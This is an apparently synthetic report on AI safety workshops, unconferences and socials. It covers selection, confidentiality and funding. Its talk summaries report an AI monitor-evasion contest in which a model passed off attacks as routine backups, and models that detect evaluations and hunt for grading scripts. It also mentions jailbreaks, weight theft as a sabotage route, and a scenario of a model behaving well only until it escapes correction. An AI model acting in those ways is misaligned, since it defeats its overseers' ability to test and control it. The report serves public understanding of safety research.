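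Organizers tend to find guests through people they already know. FAR.AI wanted its programs manager to "leverage an existing network" in bringing guests to its events, according to Remotive. It also encouraged readers of its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* to pass the application form on to anyone who might want to attend. A recommendation can be better evidence than a CV, because a colleague knows whether someone is careful, generous with ideas or hard to work with. But each round of recommendations reaches mostly the friends and coworkers of earlier guests, so a researcher at a university with no safety group may never hear of the form and never apply.

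An open form partly fixes this. FAR.AI asks applicants how they heard of the events, so it could measure how much the form helps by comparing the share of strangers among applicants with their share among guests. It has not published such a comparison.

Publications are quick to check and give some evidence of ability, which is presumably why FAR.AI is so keen on Google Scholar links. But they reflect past work, often in another field, and they accumulate with age. Selecting by publications also excludes people whose employers do not let them publish. If a workshop is meant to bring new researchers into alignment, its staff need to predict what people will do next, and citation counts are a poor guide to that for students and people changing careers.

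Lim's invitation is some evidence that FAR.AI considers more than safety publications, because she was new to the field. But she had won a fellowship that rejected more than 99% of its applicants. When one selective program relies on another's judgment, it saves time but also takes on the other's mistakes. Someone the fellowship wrongly rejected applies to the next program with a weaker record than someone it accepted, even if the two were equally promising a year earlier.

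All of this is hard to detect when the criteria are unstated. FAR.AI's form gives no standard beyond "background and interests", so applicants have to guess what to emphasize, and those who know an insider will guess better. There are reasons to keep the criteria loose. TAISU's hosts could publish a minimum because they were setting a bar, whereas FAR.AI has to choose among more qualified people than it can seat, and the mix it needs changes from one edition to the next. A detailed checklist would also encourage applicants to write whatever it rewarded. FAR.AI could still announce, for each workshop, roughly how many places it had for newcomers and which fields it was short of.

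### What is missing from the public record

FAR.AI appears to have published no acceptance rate for any Alignment Workshop. Its reviews, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, give approximate attendance and the kinds of institution guests came from, but not the number of applicants, the number of returning guests, or a breakdown by country, gender or career stage. FAR.AI has at least some of the demographic data, since the form includes optional questions about region and pronouns.

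Organizers could publish more about who attends. Black in AI, a group for Black researchers, posted online the names and institutions of participants in its 2018 NeurIPS workshop. Organizers of off-the-record meetings have a better reason to keep names private, but they could publish totals by region or career stage without identifying anyone.

Black in AI also offered travel grants, with a public deadline, and explained that the amounts would depend on how many people applied and where they were coming from. FAR.AI advertised financial aid for its San Diego event alongside the ticket prices, but did not specify in the announcement whether the aid covered flights. There seems to be no public account of how many people received help or how much.

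FAR.AI also does not appear to offer public guidance on visas, and its form has no question about them. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, sponsored two workshops whose participants had struggled to travel. Its *Join PAI at NeurIPS 2019* (2019) called the denial of entry visas a "persistent problem" for international conferences. A researcher who already has a visa for ICML can usually attend a workshop in the same city a day earlier. Someone coming only for the workshop has no conference to supply a supporting letter, and may have to decide whether to apply for a visa before knowing whether they will be invited.

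## What happens at an Alignment Workshop and what is made public

Guests at an Alignment Workshop spend one or two days listening to short talks and meeting one another. FAR.AI later publishes most of the talks. The conversations stay private, and guests need permission to report them.

### Two days in San Diego

The December 2025 workshop in San Diego had 12 main talks and 18 lightning talks. It also had an opening survey, a keynote, an interview, a panel of funders and a closing session with staff from three frontier labs.

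Gleave opened with a review of the year. The risks he listed were misuse, misalignment and destabilization, in which many systems that each work more or less properly do harm together. He illustrated the first two with recent incidents. Anthropic had disrupted a group that was using its coding agent to attack 30 targets. The company believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. OpenAI had rolled back a model that flattered its users too much. FAR.AI's own testers had needed only a week or two to find universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for almost any harmful request, for both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

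The survey gave the guests a common starting point, which was useful because the speakers alone included experts on privacy, biology and democratic institutions. A specialist would have known much of the material already.

In his keynote, Yoshua Bengio presented "Scientist AI", a plan for systems that make predictions without having goals of their own. As FAR.AI describes it in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, developers would rewrite the training data so that verified facts look different from claims people have merely made. A model could then learn to distinguish what is true from what people say.

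The main talks were mostly about experiments and experience with current models. Asa Cooper Stickland of UK AISI described a contest in which one team tried to get a coding model's harmful actions past an AI monitor and another team improved the defenses. After three rounds, 6% of attacks still succeeded when the monitor was limited to a 1% false alarm rate. The model had learned to present attacks as routine work, such as making a security backup.

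On the second day, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. A panel of funders followed. The closing session, "Safety at the Frontiers", had speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Guests also had breakout discussions, posters and one-to-one meetings. At the London workshop three months later, Kyungeun Lim joined a discussion group on interpretability and got better at describing her project by explaining it to many people over the two days, as she recounts in *My First AI Safety Workshop*.

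### What guests could learn from the talks

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described how models had begun to write in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. Apollo first saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this spontaneously, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In a later study with OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% in an early version of a model to 20.6% in a late version from the same training run. The late version also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

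If a model behaves well because it is being tested, the result is poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Apollo checked for this by editing the models' reasoning. Covert misbehavior increased when the researchers removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. The effect was clear but partial, and Hobbhahn had several possible explanations but did not know which was right.

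Those experiments were already in a paper. Hobbhahn added practical advice about building tests, which now includes a step to convince the model that the situation is real. More realism can make this harder, because models are often wrong about the world. For example, a model may be confused about today's date and take the correct one as a sign that it is being tested. In one scenario, Apollo wanted to tell a model in OpenAI's o4-mini series about its successor. The model would not accept that o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model must be GPT-5, so the team had to change the whole setup.

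Hobbhahn also worried that any remedy might only make the problem less visible. A later review, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, illustrates how that could look with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that adjusted to being tested without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda presented two blog posts he had published the previous day. In one of them, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole models. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on tasks that researchers can already study.

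Nanda attributed the change partly to disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team had spent most of 2024 on them. For the first half of the year it tried to improve the technique's scores and learned little, so it then began trying to put the technique to use. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations when researchers did not know what to look for, but much simpler methods worked better for detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

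One of his examples was a partial remedy for the problem Hobbhahn had described on Monday. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed perfectly aligned, but it had recognized that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so the researchers could use them again. Attendees who heard this on Tuesday could debate it with Nanda at his poster that afternoon.

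Samuel Bowman of Anthropic gave a talk on governance inside a company, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic had recently published a 60-page report of this general type on Claude Opus 4, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the model was very low. Bowman began with the argument that Anthropic had meant to make but abandoned.

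Anthropic originally planned to make three independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of attempting it, and that staff would catch it if it tried. The first was already doubtful, because an unmonitored model could do a good deal of harm. The evidence on intentions was better, but it could not exclude rare cases in which something in a conversation made the model act out of character. Bowman said that no frontier lab yet had all the monitoring it would need to argue convincingly that it would catch sabotage.

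Anthropic instead identified nine routes to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights, and combined dozens of smaller claims to argue that each route was unlikely. Most of the work was asking people who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. The project took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. It also uncovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes.

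Hobbhahn, Nanda and Bowman had all published their main findings before they spoke, though Nanda had done so only a day earlier. The guests gained mostly from hearing about failed plans and working methods, which authors tend to leave out of papers. They could also question people who knew more. When Hobbhahn explained where he thought Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests came from, he asked "Sam", presumably Bowman, to correct him if he was wrong. The guests' head start was short, since by 17 December, about two weeks after the talks, FAR.AI was telling readers that the recordings were online.

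### How the program changed after San Francisco

The first workshop, in February 2023, was closer to an introductory course. Researchers who already worked on alignment gave the long talks, while academics such as Percy Liang and Aleksander Madry presented their work in lightning talks.

In *Opening Remarks*, Ilya Sutskever argued to the guests that alignment would get harder. A speech recognition system learns from examples that people have labeled and understand well, so its behavior rarely surprises anyone. A language model learns from a huge amount of internet text, so developers know much less about what it has learned. He mentioned Sydney, the erratic personality that had just emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, is even harder to control because it can find solutions that nobody thought of. AlphaZero, a game-playing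 program trained this way, found a new way to play a game that people had studied for thousands of years. Sutskever then asked how anyone would check a 100,000-line program written by such a system.

Other speakers were just as modest about their talks. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, warned that his would be "completely non-technical" and invited objections. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, told the audience to expect ideas for making progress, not solutions. In *Aligning Massive Models* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt tried to connect failures in existing systems with those people feared in future ones, which he described as bridging the disconnect Sutskever had talked about.

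The change is easiest to see in how speakers treated models' knowledge of their own situation. Cotra (2023), in *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, asked what would happen if a model understood how people trained and tested it. It might behave well while humans were in control and stop when they could no longer correct it. One of the made-up graphs she used to illustrate this showed larger models needing less training to pass a safety test. This could mean either that they were naturally safer or that they were better at working out what the testers wanted. When asked whether real models followed such a trend, she was not sure.

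In San Diego, Hobbhahn presented measurements showing that models were now reasoning about their graders during training, which he said had until recently been mostly "speculative and theoretical". He could show how often this part of Cotra's scenario occurred and what happened when researchers intervened. His results did not establish the rest of the scenario, in which a model seizes control once it is powerful enough.

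The workshops had thus shifted from explaining a problem to reporting work on it, though not completely. Some of the San Francisco lightning talks were already about experiments, and Bengio's keynote in San Diego was a proposal. Much of the shift came from the models. Nanda pointed out that researchers could now study behavior they could not have studied a year earlier, such as models recognizing a test.

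The Seoul workshop continued in the same direction, with reliable measurements and enforceable standards as its common theme, according to FAR.AI's account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented research on training models with lie detectors. That research had also received an honorable mention for ICML's outstanding paper award, so conference attendees could have learned of it without an invitation to the workshop.

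### The off-the-record rules

Everything at FAR.AI's Seoul workshop was off the record by default, including conversations at the venue and messages on the event's online platforms, according to the event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

There were two exceptions. A participant could explicitly agree that a conversation could be reported, either on the record or "on background", which usually means that a journalist can use the information without naming the source. Speakers in the main room could also put their talks on the record, and FAR.AI promised to make clear to the audience which talks these were.

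Journalists could walk around freely and talk to anyone, but they could record or take photographs only in on-the-record sessions or with the consent of everyone involved. Nobody could publish a photograph of an attendee without that person's consent, but photographs of speakers giving on-the-record talks were public by default. Only registered journalists and the organizers could conduct interviews for publication or write about the event for news organizations. FAR.AI could remove people who broke the rules or restrict their attendance at later events.

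These rules leave it somewhat unclear what an ordinary guest may write. Lim's essay on London describes advice from several researchers without naming them. Under a strict reading of the Seoul rules, a similar essay would need each researcher's consent, even though it identified nobody.

FAR.AI used a different default for its *Journalism Workshop*, which was meant to inform reporting on the effects and governance of AGI. The event was on background unless a speaker chose to go on the record, so journalists could use what they heard without first asking permission.

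### What FAR.AI releases

FAR.AI puts recordings on YouTube and transcripts on its website, and publishes a written recap a few weeks after the event. The event page *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists 32 recordings. They include Gleave's survey, the keynote and every main and lightning talk in the recap, so any unrecorded sessions were of other kinds.

| San Diego session | Recording listed | Coverage in the written recap |
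|---|---|---|
| Opening survey, keynote and 12 main talks | yes | a paragraph each |
| 18 lightning talks | yes | one line each |
| Interview with Ben Buchanan | no | participants only |
| Funders' panel | no | one mention, no names |
| Closing session with frontier labs | no | participants only |

Employees of three competing companies discussed safety together at the San Diego workshop, but outsiders can learn only who took part. FAR.AI has not explained why the discussion isn't public. The speakers may have asked for privacy, or the organizers may have promised it to encourage them to speak more frankly. The subject alone is probably not the reason, since staff of all three companies gave individual talks that are now public.

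FAR.AI was more open about the panels in Seoul. Its recap summarizes two of them at length and attributes positions to named people, including an official of the European AI Office who was "speaking personally". A panel can apparently be frank and worthwhile even if a summary of it is made public.

The San Francisco transcripts include the audience's questions, though many are inaudible. During Cotra's talk, one guest suggested that developers could keep a model from knowing whether it was still in training. Cotra replied that this might be hard once it was in wide use, because developers would have to remove every clue that the model had already changed the world.

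The transcripts of the San Diego talks by Gleave, Bowman, Hobbhahn and Nanda contain no audience questions. The speakers may not have taken any, since the program was full and Nanda sent people to his poster. Alternatively, FAR.AI may have cut the questions from the transcripts. Nanda ended with a slide of common objections and his answers, but the transcript does not include its text. This makes it harder than in 2023 for readers to tell where other experts disagreed.

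The recaps are convenient but not always exact. In its summary of Hobbhahn's talk, FAR.AI writes that awareness of tests started at 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and jumped to 20.6% in experimental models, which compares models from two companies. In the talk, Hobbhahn gave a cleaner comparison, a rise from 2% to 20.6% between two versions of the same OpenAI model. Readers can discover this discrepancy only because the transcript is public, so they cannot check FAR.AI's account of an unrecorded discussion in the same way.

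### The Post-AGI workshops

Other organizers have combined a selected audience with public talks. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organized a workshop beside ICML on 14 July 2025 about what society might look like after AGI (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). Prospective guests filled out an expression of interest form, as they do for FAR.AI. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the event, describes the attendees as a "highly curated mix" of researchers and policy experts in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

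The workshop had two keynotes and 11 shorter talks. Joe Carlsmith asked whether people with good values could compete with those who wanted only to replicate and use up resources as fast as possible. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens worse. The next speaker, Liam Patell of the research organization GovAI, used game theory to argue that citizens' welfare could survive under some conditions, such as when only two states are competing. The organizers published videos of all 13 talks.

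Duvenaud wrote in his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which AGI existed and human interests were respected, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He regretted not pushing the speakers to make more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December, the day after the Alignment Workshop there ended. Its draft program, in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, combined talks with lightly moderated discussions and time for one-to-one conversations. Duvenaud later began posting its videos and transcripts. The organizers scheduled the third workshop for two days in Berkeley in May 2026, according to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*.

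### Arguments for and against privacy

Privacy is most useful for unfinished work. In London, one researcher showed Lim a draft when they had just met. People might be more reluctant to do that if a stranger could quote them the next day.

Employees of AI companies have more to lose from a careless remark. In his San Diego survey, Gleave noted that developers once published most of what they knew about building language models but now keep much of it secret, including their models' parameter counts. An off-the-record rule does not release employees from a duty of confidentiality, but it may let them criticize a common method, or admit to being unsure about one, without a journalist presenting this as the company's position.

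Privacy matters less for prepared talks. Speaking on the record, Nanda bluntly dismissed much of his field's earlier ambition, and Bowman admitted that his employer lacked some of the monitoring it needed. But speakers can plan a talk more carefully than their answers in a conversation.

The main argument against privacy is that outsiders cannot check what they cannot hear or quote. The Seoul speakers described how little the public already knows. Alan Chan of GovAI pointed out that nobody outside the labs knows how far they have automated their own research. Cozmin Ududec of UK AISI argued that governments need technical expertise and independent evaluators just to tell what is solid and what is missing in a published safety report. Claims made over lunch are even harder to assess. Guests cannot cite the alarming ones and may pass on the reassuring ones as common knowledge without any evidence.

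Independent reviewers can check confidential information if someone arranges it. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a longer, unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4 and let it request information from many parts of the company. METR then wrote its own review, which disagreed on some details but accepted the conclusion. Bowman said it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and how to share the files. Claims made in private at a workshop get no similar review, and reviewing most of them would be impractical.

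Duvenaud had hoped the July workshop would make more people realize that there was no plan for life after AGI, but he feared it would look as if experts were "calmly handling the situation". His workshop at least published the talks, so viewers could see how tentative they were, whereas an unrecorded session shows outsiders only a list of famous speakers.

Not publishing private conversations therefore seems reasonable, and FAR.AI already publishes nearly all the prepared talks. Withholding the closing session in San Diego is harder to defend, because the public has a strong interest in what frontier labs tell other researchers about safety. FAR.AI could have asked the speakers to approve a short summary, which would have given outsiders something to examine while protecting the discussion.

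## Unconferences and safety socials

An unconference starts with a mostly empty schedule, which participants fill with their own sessions. Several small groups then meet at once, usually each with a moderator. Unconferences and socials are easier to get into than curated workshops, but newcomers may find it harder to benefit from them.

### How an unconference works

Machine learning researchers used the unconference format before safety researchers adopted it. *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (Krakovna, 2016) describes a self-organizing conference that Ian Goodfellow arranged at OpenAI's new office. The organizers wanted people to present unfinished ideas as well as finished research. Most of the schedule was two-hour blocks on broad topics such as reinforcement learning, moderated by volunteers.

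Krakovna, Nate Soares and Jelena Luketina moderated one block on AI safety, which turned into a broad introductory question-and-answer session. One question was how an AI's objective could take in the values of all humanity. The moderators replied that an AI's values must first fall within the small range compatible with human life and wishes, and that someone must then average over that range fairly. People mostly notice how human values differ, so they overestimate how hard the averaging is and underestimate how hard it is to get into the range.

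The group also discussed whether lists of rules could keep a system safe. A list of forbidden actions leaves unforeseen loopholes, while a list of permitted actions would rule out creative solutions, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The session was good for machine learning researchers who had never had the chance to ask such questions, though a specialist may have found it elementary.

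Google hosted the 2018 edition in Toronto on 30 November and 1 December, the two days before NeurIPS opened in Montreal. According to Atay, Khetarpal and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018*, participants nominated the topics and volunteered as moderators and note-takers. They held 16 discussions on the first day, each about an hour long, several at a time.

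Groups in the first hour ranged from five people discussing autonomous vehicles to more than 40 discussing adversarial examples, with 15 discussing AI education and 35 discussing reinforcement learning in real life. With equal speaking time, each person in the smallest group would have had 12 minutes and each person in the largest less than 90 seconds. In a group of 40, a few people talk and the rest mostly listen. Krakovna had noticed the same problem in 2016 and preferred the smaller sessions, especially those whose moderators wrote the main points on a whiteboard. She had more interesting conversations than at other conferences, but also more "auditory overload".

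Safety came up in Toronto even in sessions on other topics. The notes that Atay and colleagues compiled on the reinforcement learning session include the worry that a system rewarded for reducing sickness might do so by killing everyone. Participants can discuss a tangent like this for as long as it interests them, whereas a speaker with more slides to present usually has to move on.

Organizers turn proposals into a timetable in different ways. Linda Linsefors gave participants an empty schedule to fill at TAISU, a four-day safety unconference in Blackpool, England, in August 2019. For its 2024 online unconference, Horizon Omega wrote an algorithm that scheduled sessions according to participants' preferences and availability. An empty schedule is simpler, but sessions that the same people want to attend can easily overlap.

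### The AI Safety Unconference at NeurIPS

Orpheus Lummis and colleagues do not appear to have published the attendance or program of the AI Safety Unconferences they held alongside NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. The 2022 meeting in New Orleans, which Lummis organized with Mauricio Luduena, is much better documented.

| Time | Monday 28 November 2022 |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | Opening and breakfast |
| 9:30–12:00 | Moderated discussions and one-to-one meetings |
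| 12:00–13:30 | Lightning talks and lunch |
| 13:30–15:30 | Moderated discussions and one-to-one meetings |
| 15:30–16:00 | Closing |

Participants spent four and a half of the seven hours in conversation. The organizers asked each of them to contribute either a 30-minute discussion or a 10-minute talk. The schedule had room for nine rounds of discussion, with several groups in each, and at most nine talks. Participants signed up for discussions and booked one-to-one meetings on Swapcard, an app that FAR.AI later used for its workshops. They could also talk in an online chat room before they arrived, although the organizers initially forgot to open it.

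One person who wanted to attend thought the plan looked vague and late. Before deciding, they asked how many others had committed and what experience the organizers had. The organizers responded by adding details of the earlier meetings, testimonials from guests and some information about themselves. By then, the only flight that would have worked for this person had sold out.

More notice would have solved the travel problem, but it is harder for any unconference to tell people who else will be there. Unlike a curated workshop, which can advertise its speakers, an unconference can advertise only its participants, and many of them are waiting to see who else signs up. The New Orleans organizers dealt with this by naming institutions from which people had confirmed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Stanford. *Join the Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU)*, an announcement for the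 later online series, asked people to register if they were more than 50% certain of attending. It also encouraged them to respond publicly as a signal to others, because the quality of such an event depends on who attends.

### The online successor

The online series seems to have two origins. Lummis's organization ran it after the meetings at NeurIPS, but Horizon Omega thanks Linsefors and AI Safety Camp, a program in which teams carry out safety projects, for starting it. The 2024 edition ran from 23 to 26 May and had 40 sessions, one fewer than the year before. Participants voted for the ten best, which shared no obvious theme and included Steve Omohundro's session on provably safe AI and one about experiments in building local communities.

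Only about 60 to 100 of the 400 people who registered took part in sessions, though 140 to 150 joined the event's chat server. Registering for an online event takes little commitment, whereas someone who has already flown to New Orleans and is free on the Monday will probably attend.

The organizers' survey found that 95% of respondents considered the event a net positive compared with what they would otherwise have done, but only 19 people answered. Most of them, 12, called it only somewhat positive, while four found it significantly more valuable than the alternative, two called it a game changer, and one thought it a waste of time. People who left after one dull session were probably less likely to fill in the form.

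Respondents attended four or five sessions on average. If they were typical, each session had about 7 to 11 people, which is a good size for a discussion. The organizers were less happy with their system for introducing participants to one another, because the registration form had given the software too little information about them. Such introductions matter more online, where participants don't meet by chance during breaks. The organizers also wanted to invite more senior researchers next time.

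Horizon Omega, which volunteers ran in 2025, describes seminars, talks in Montreal and a workshop in its review of that year, but no unconference. Other organizers continued the online format. *MAISU 2026* announced a "Minimal AI Safety Unconference" for 24 to 27 April 2026, where anyone could add a talk, discussion or debate to the schedule. Teams from AI Safety Camp would also present their projects. The dates overlapped with ICLR in Rio de Janeiro, so the organizers were probably not relying on ICLR attendees.

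The new event was open to anyone who wanted to help prevent an AI catastrophe, whatever their background. In Blackpool, Linsefors had instead required some previous involvement in AI safety so that discussions could start at a high level. Without such a requirement, a session can easily become an introduction to the subject, as OpenAI's did in 2016, but the requirement excludes people who would have benefited from an introduction.

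### How a conference chooses its socials

Proposing an official social takes far less work than proposing an official workshop. NeurIPS asks for one page with the organizers' names and institutions, a description of the activities and an estimate of attendance. A small committee under the social chairs selects the proposals. Each social needs at least two organizers from different institutions, so a company or university group cannot use the slot by itself.

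The committee prefers socials that would appeal to at least 150 to 200 people. About that many attended the whole Alignment Workshop in New Orleans, so a social on AI safety in general has a better chance of being accepted than one on a narrow alignment problem. The committee also wants discussion instead of ordinary research talks, and suggests debates, round tables and "academic speed dating". But the room has theatre seating, a podium microphone and a panel table, so a panel is the easiest format to run. The organizers must be out by 9 p.m.

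ICLR takes proposals for socials through an online form, on a much shorter timetable. For its 2026 meeting, it accepted proposals until 17 March and promised decisions ten days later, less than four weeks before the first socials. A safety group that had missed the workshop deadline by months could still get into the official program this way. However, ICLR reserved the right to combine or move socials, and its sessions typically last only an hour and a half.

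The ML Safety Social, an official event at NeurIPS 2022, had very little structure. Krueger and colleagues described the evening as "semi-structured" and listed possible topics of conversation but no speakers. Guests could book one-to-one meetings in advance.

The official safety social at NeurIPS 2025 was more like a small public event. Connor Smith and Shannon Yang were its listed organizers. It lasted two hours, including a 30-minute panel on AI agents that gave strangers something to talk about. NeurIPS listed three other socials at the same time, including one on AI in peer review. The next evening, people met in the same ballroom for a social on evaluating AI agents, and its organizers included safety among the things to measure.

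### Safety socials in 2025 and 2026

Safety researchers at NeurIPS 2025 could choose from at least three socials. FAR.AI held an open one at the Omni hotel on Monday evening, between the two days of its Alignment Workshop, and asked people to RSVP by Sunday. The official panel was on Wednesday. The UK AI Security Institute also held a party.

| Date | Social | Conference | Host | In the official program |
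|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | San Diego Alignment Workshop Open Social | NeurIPS | FAR.AI | no |
| 3 December 2025 | Agents Safety Panel | NeurIPS | Center for AI Safety and UK AISI | yes |
| December 2025 | UK AISI social | NeurIPS | UK AISI | no |
| 23 January 2026 | AI Safety Social, Singapore | AAAI | several partners | no |
| April 2026 | UK AISI social | ICLR | UK AISI | no |
| 24 April 2026 | Cooperation in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems | ICLR | Cooperative AI Foundation and Institute for Decentralized AI | yes |
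| 9 July 2026 | Cooperative AI | ICML | not named | yes |

The official programs in 2026 had less on safety. Neither ICLR nor ICML listed a social on AI safety in general. ICLR had socials on digital smell technology, real estate and salary negotiation. Its closest to AI safety was on how AI agents cooperate when nobody controls the whole system, and the hosts named AI safety as one of several fields they hoped to attract. ICML chose 12 socials, and safety again appeared only in the description of a session on cooperation. Another ICML social addressed a related concern, training powerful models collectively to protect against a few companies holding too much power. The lists don't show whether the conferences rejected safety socials or nobody proposed one.

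Independent hosts filled part of the gap. In Rio, the UK AI Security Institute held a party like its earlier one in San Diego, with food, drinks, registration and a waitlist, at a venue five minutes' drive from the conference. It used both parties to recruit, mentioning open jobs for researchers and engineers in the invitations, and its technical staff grew from nearly 90 to about 100 between the two. This suits guests looking for work, but others may feel less free to criticize the institute's research at a party given by a possible employer. Guests also had to be over 21, which excludes many undergraduates. The social in Singapore was more welcoming to students, since SGInnovate explicitly invited those who were just exploring AI governance.

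Seoul had no obvious substitute. FAR.AI's account of its one-day workshop there, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, mentions neither an open social nor an unconference. The South Korean government's forum on the following two days included a workshop and live contest in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. But according to Luma, it ran at the same time as ICML's main sessions, so people with conference tickets had to choose between them.

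### Open socials beside workshops, and the Vienna sequence

The largest safety socials with known attendance were the open ones FAR.AI held alongside its workshops. More than 500 people came in New Orleans in 2023, according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, and about 250 came in Vienna in July 2024. NeurIPS and ICML do not seem to publish headcounts for their official socials, so their attendance can't be compared with that of the FAR.AI events.

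The smaller party, in Vienna, may have been better for meeting experts. The New Orleans workshop had 149 participants, who made up at most 30% of the guests at the social. The Vienna workshop had 129, who could have made up half. A newcomer who talked to ten random guests over two hours would have met, on average, at most three workshop participants in New Orleans and about five in Vienna. The real numbers were probably lower, because some participants will have gone to dinner and others will have talked to people they already knew.

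In Vienna, FAR.AI combined an invitation-only workshop, an open social and an unconference. The workshop's guests heard 11 invited speakers and 12 lightning talks on Sunday, before the social. Tan reports that Monday's unconference had nearly 100 participants, 18 lightning talks and five sessions.

The order makes sense because the talks gave people something to discuss. On Sunday, for example, Nicholas Carlini warned that a decade of work on adversarial attacks had produced thousands of papers and little progress. He urged alignment researchers to choose problems carefully and develop good ways to evaluate solutions before spending years on them. Anyone who thought this unfair, or feared it applied to their own project, could have argued about it over drinks and again on Monday. Newcomers who had not been invited to Sunday's talks could hear about it from people who had.

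A larger share of participants also gave lightning talks on the Monday, about one in five against one in eleven on the Sunday. Counting invited speakers, the share who spoke was almost equal on the two days, so the unconference divided the time more evenly but did not have more speakers for its size. Five sessions for nearly 100 people would have meant groups of about 20 if all the sessions ran at once, and larger ones if they did not. Groups of that size are far too large for everyone to join in.

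Two of the three moderators of OpenAI's 2016 safety session were on stage that Sunday. Krakovna sat on the opening panel, and Luketina gave a lightning talk with Herbie Bradley on the work of the British government's AI safety institute. The 2016 session probably didn't change the course of their careers, but it shows that an unconference can put a newcomer in a small room with people who will later be prominent, while they are still easy to approach.

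### What newcomers get from each format

A social suits people who are still deciding whether AI safety interests them. They don't need a project, publications or a prepared question, and they lose only an evening if it goes badly. But newcomers have to approach strangers in a loud room where many people already know one another. ICML's social chairs evidently recognize the problem, because one of the 12 socials they chose for 2026 offered early-career researchers a structured way to practice networking. A short panel or an app for booking meetings also helps. Without such help, confident people and those with well-known employers are likely to have most of the good conversations.

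An unconference works better for someone with a half-finished project. A student who proposes a discussion on a narrow problem will find out within half an hour who else cares about it, and can lead the discussion without having been chosen as a speaker. People with nothing to propose can still join a group, and may learn more than they would from a talk because they can interrupt. But the quality depends on the volunteer moderators and on who turns up. Beginners grouped together may leave confident in wrong answers, which is one good reason for the online organizers to want more senior researchers.

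Curated workshops give newcomers a more reliable overview of the field than unconferences do, because organizers choose the speakers and check that the topics fit together. They also leave speakers with a better public record of their talks. Tan names the lightning-talk speakers at the Vienna workshop and summarizes what they said, but names none of the people who gave the 18 talks at the unconference the next day.

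## What the events cost and who pays

Grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, appear to pay for most of the Alignment Workshop series. It recommended a $166,500 grant to FAR.AI for the December 2023 workshop in New Orleans. Most of the money it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

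### The cost per participant

The New Orleans workshop had 149 participants, so the grant came to about $1,117 per participant, or $560 a day. The full cost may have been higher, because FAR.AI had other money that could have paid for staff time, including $460,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for general support.

The figure may also be too high, since the open social for more than 500 guests presumably drew on the same budget, but that probably makes less difference. The ML safety social at NeurIPS 2022 had a budget of $5,200, and even if FAR.AI spent three times as much on its own social, the workshop would still have cost over $1,000 per participant. Neither calculation includes guests' flights and hotels.

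Part of the cost comes from holding the event outside the conference, because FAR.AI had to find the room and equipment that official workshops get for free.

### Grants for the later workshops

The later workshops seem to have no separate public grants. Open Philanthropy instead began funding FAR.Futures, FAR.AI's program of events, outreach and other field-building. It recommended $1.8 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, 2024) and, a year later, another $6.65 million over two years (Good Ventures, *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, 2025). The largest grant, listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, was mainly for research.

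| Date | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $166,500 | one event | New Orleans Alignment Workshop |
| April 2024 | $1,800,000 | two years | FAR.Futures |
| April 2025 | $6,650,000 | two years | FAR.Futures |
| September 2025 | $28,675,000 | three years | research and governance teams, internships and fellowships |

The second FAR.Futures grant arrived when the first still had a year to run. Spread evenly, the two grants provided $900,000 in the first year and about $4.2 million in the second.

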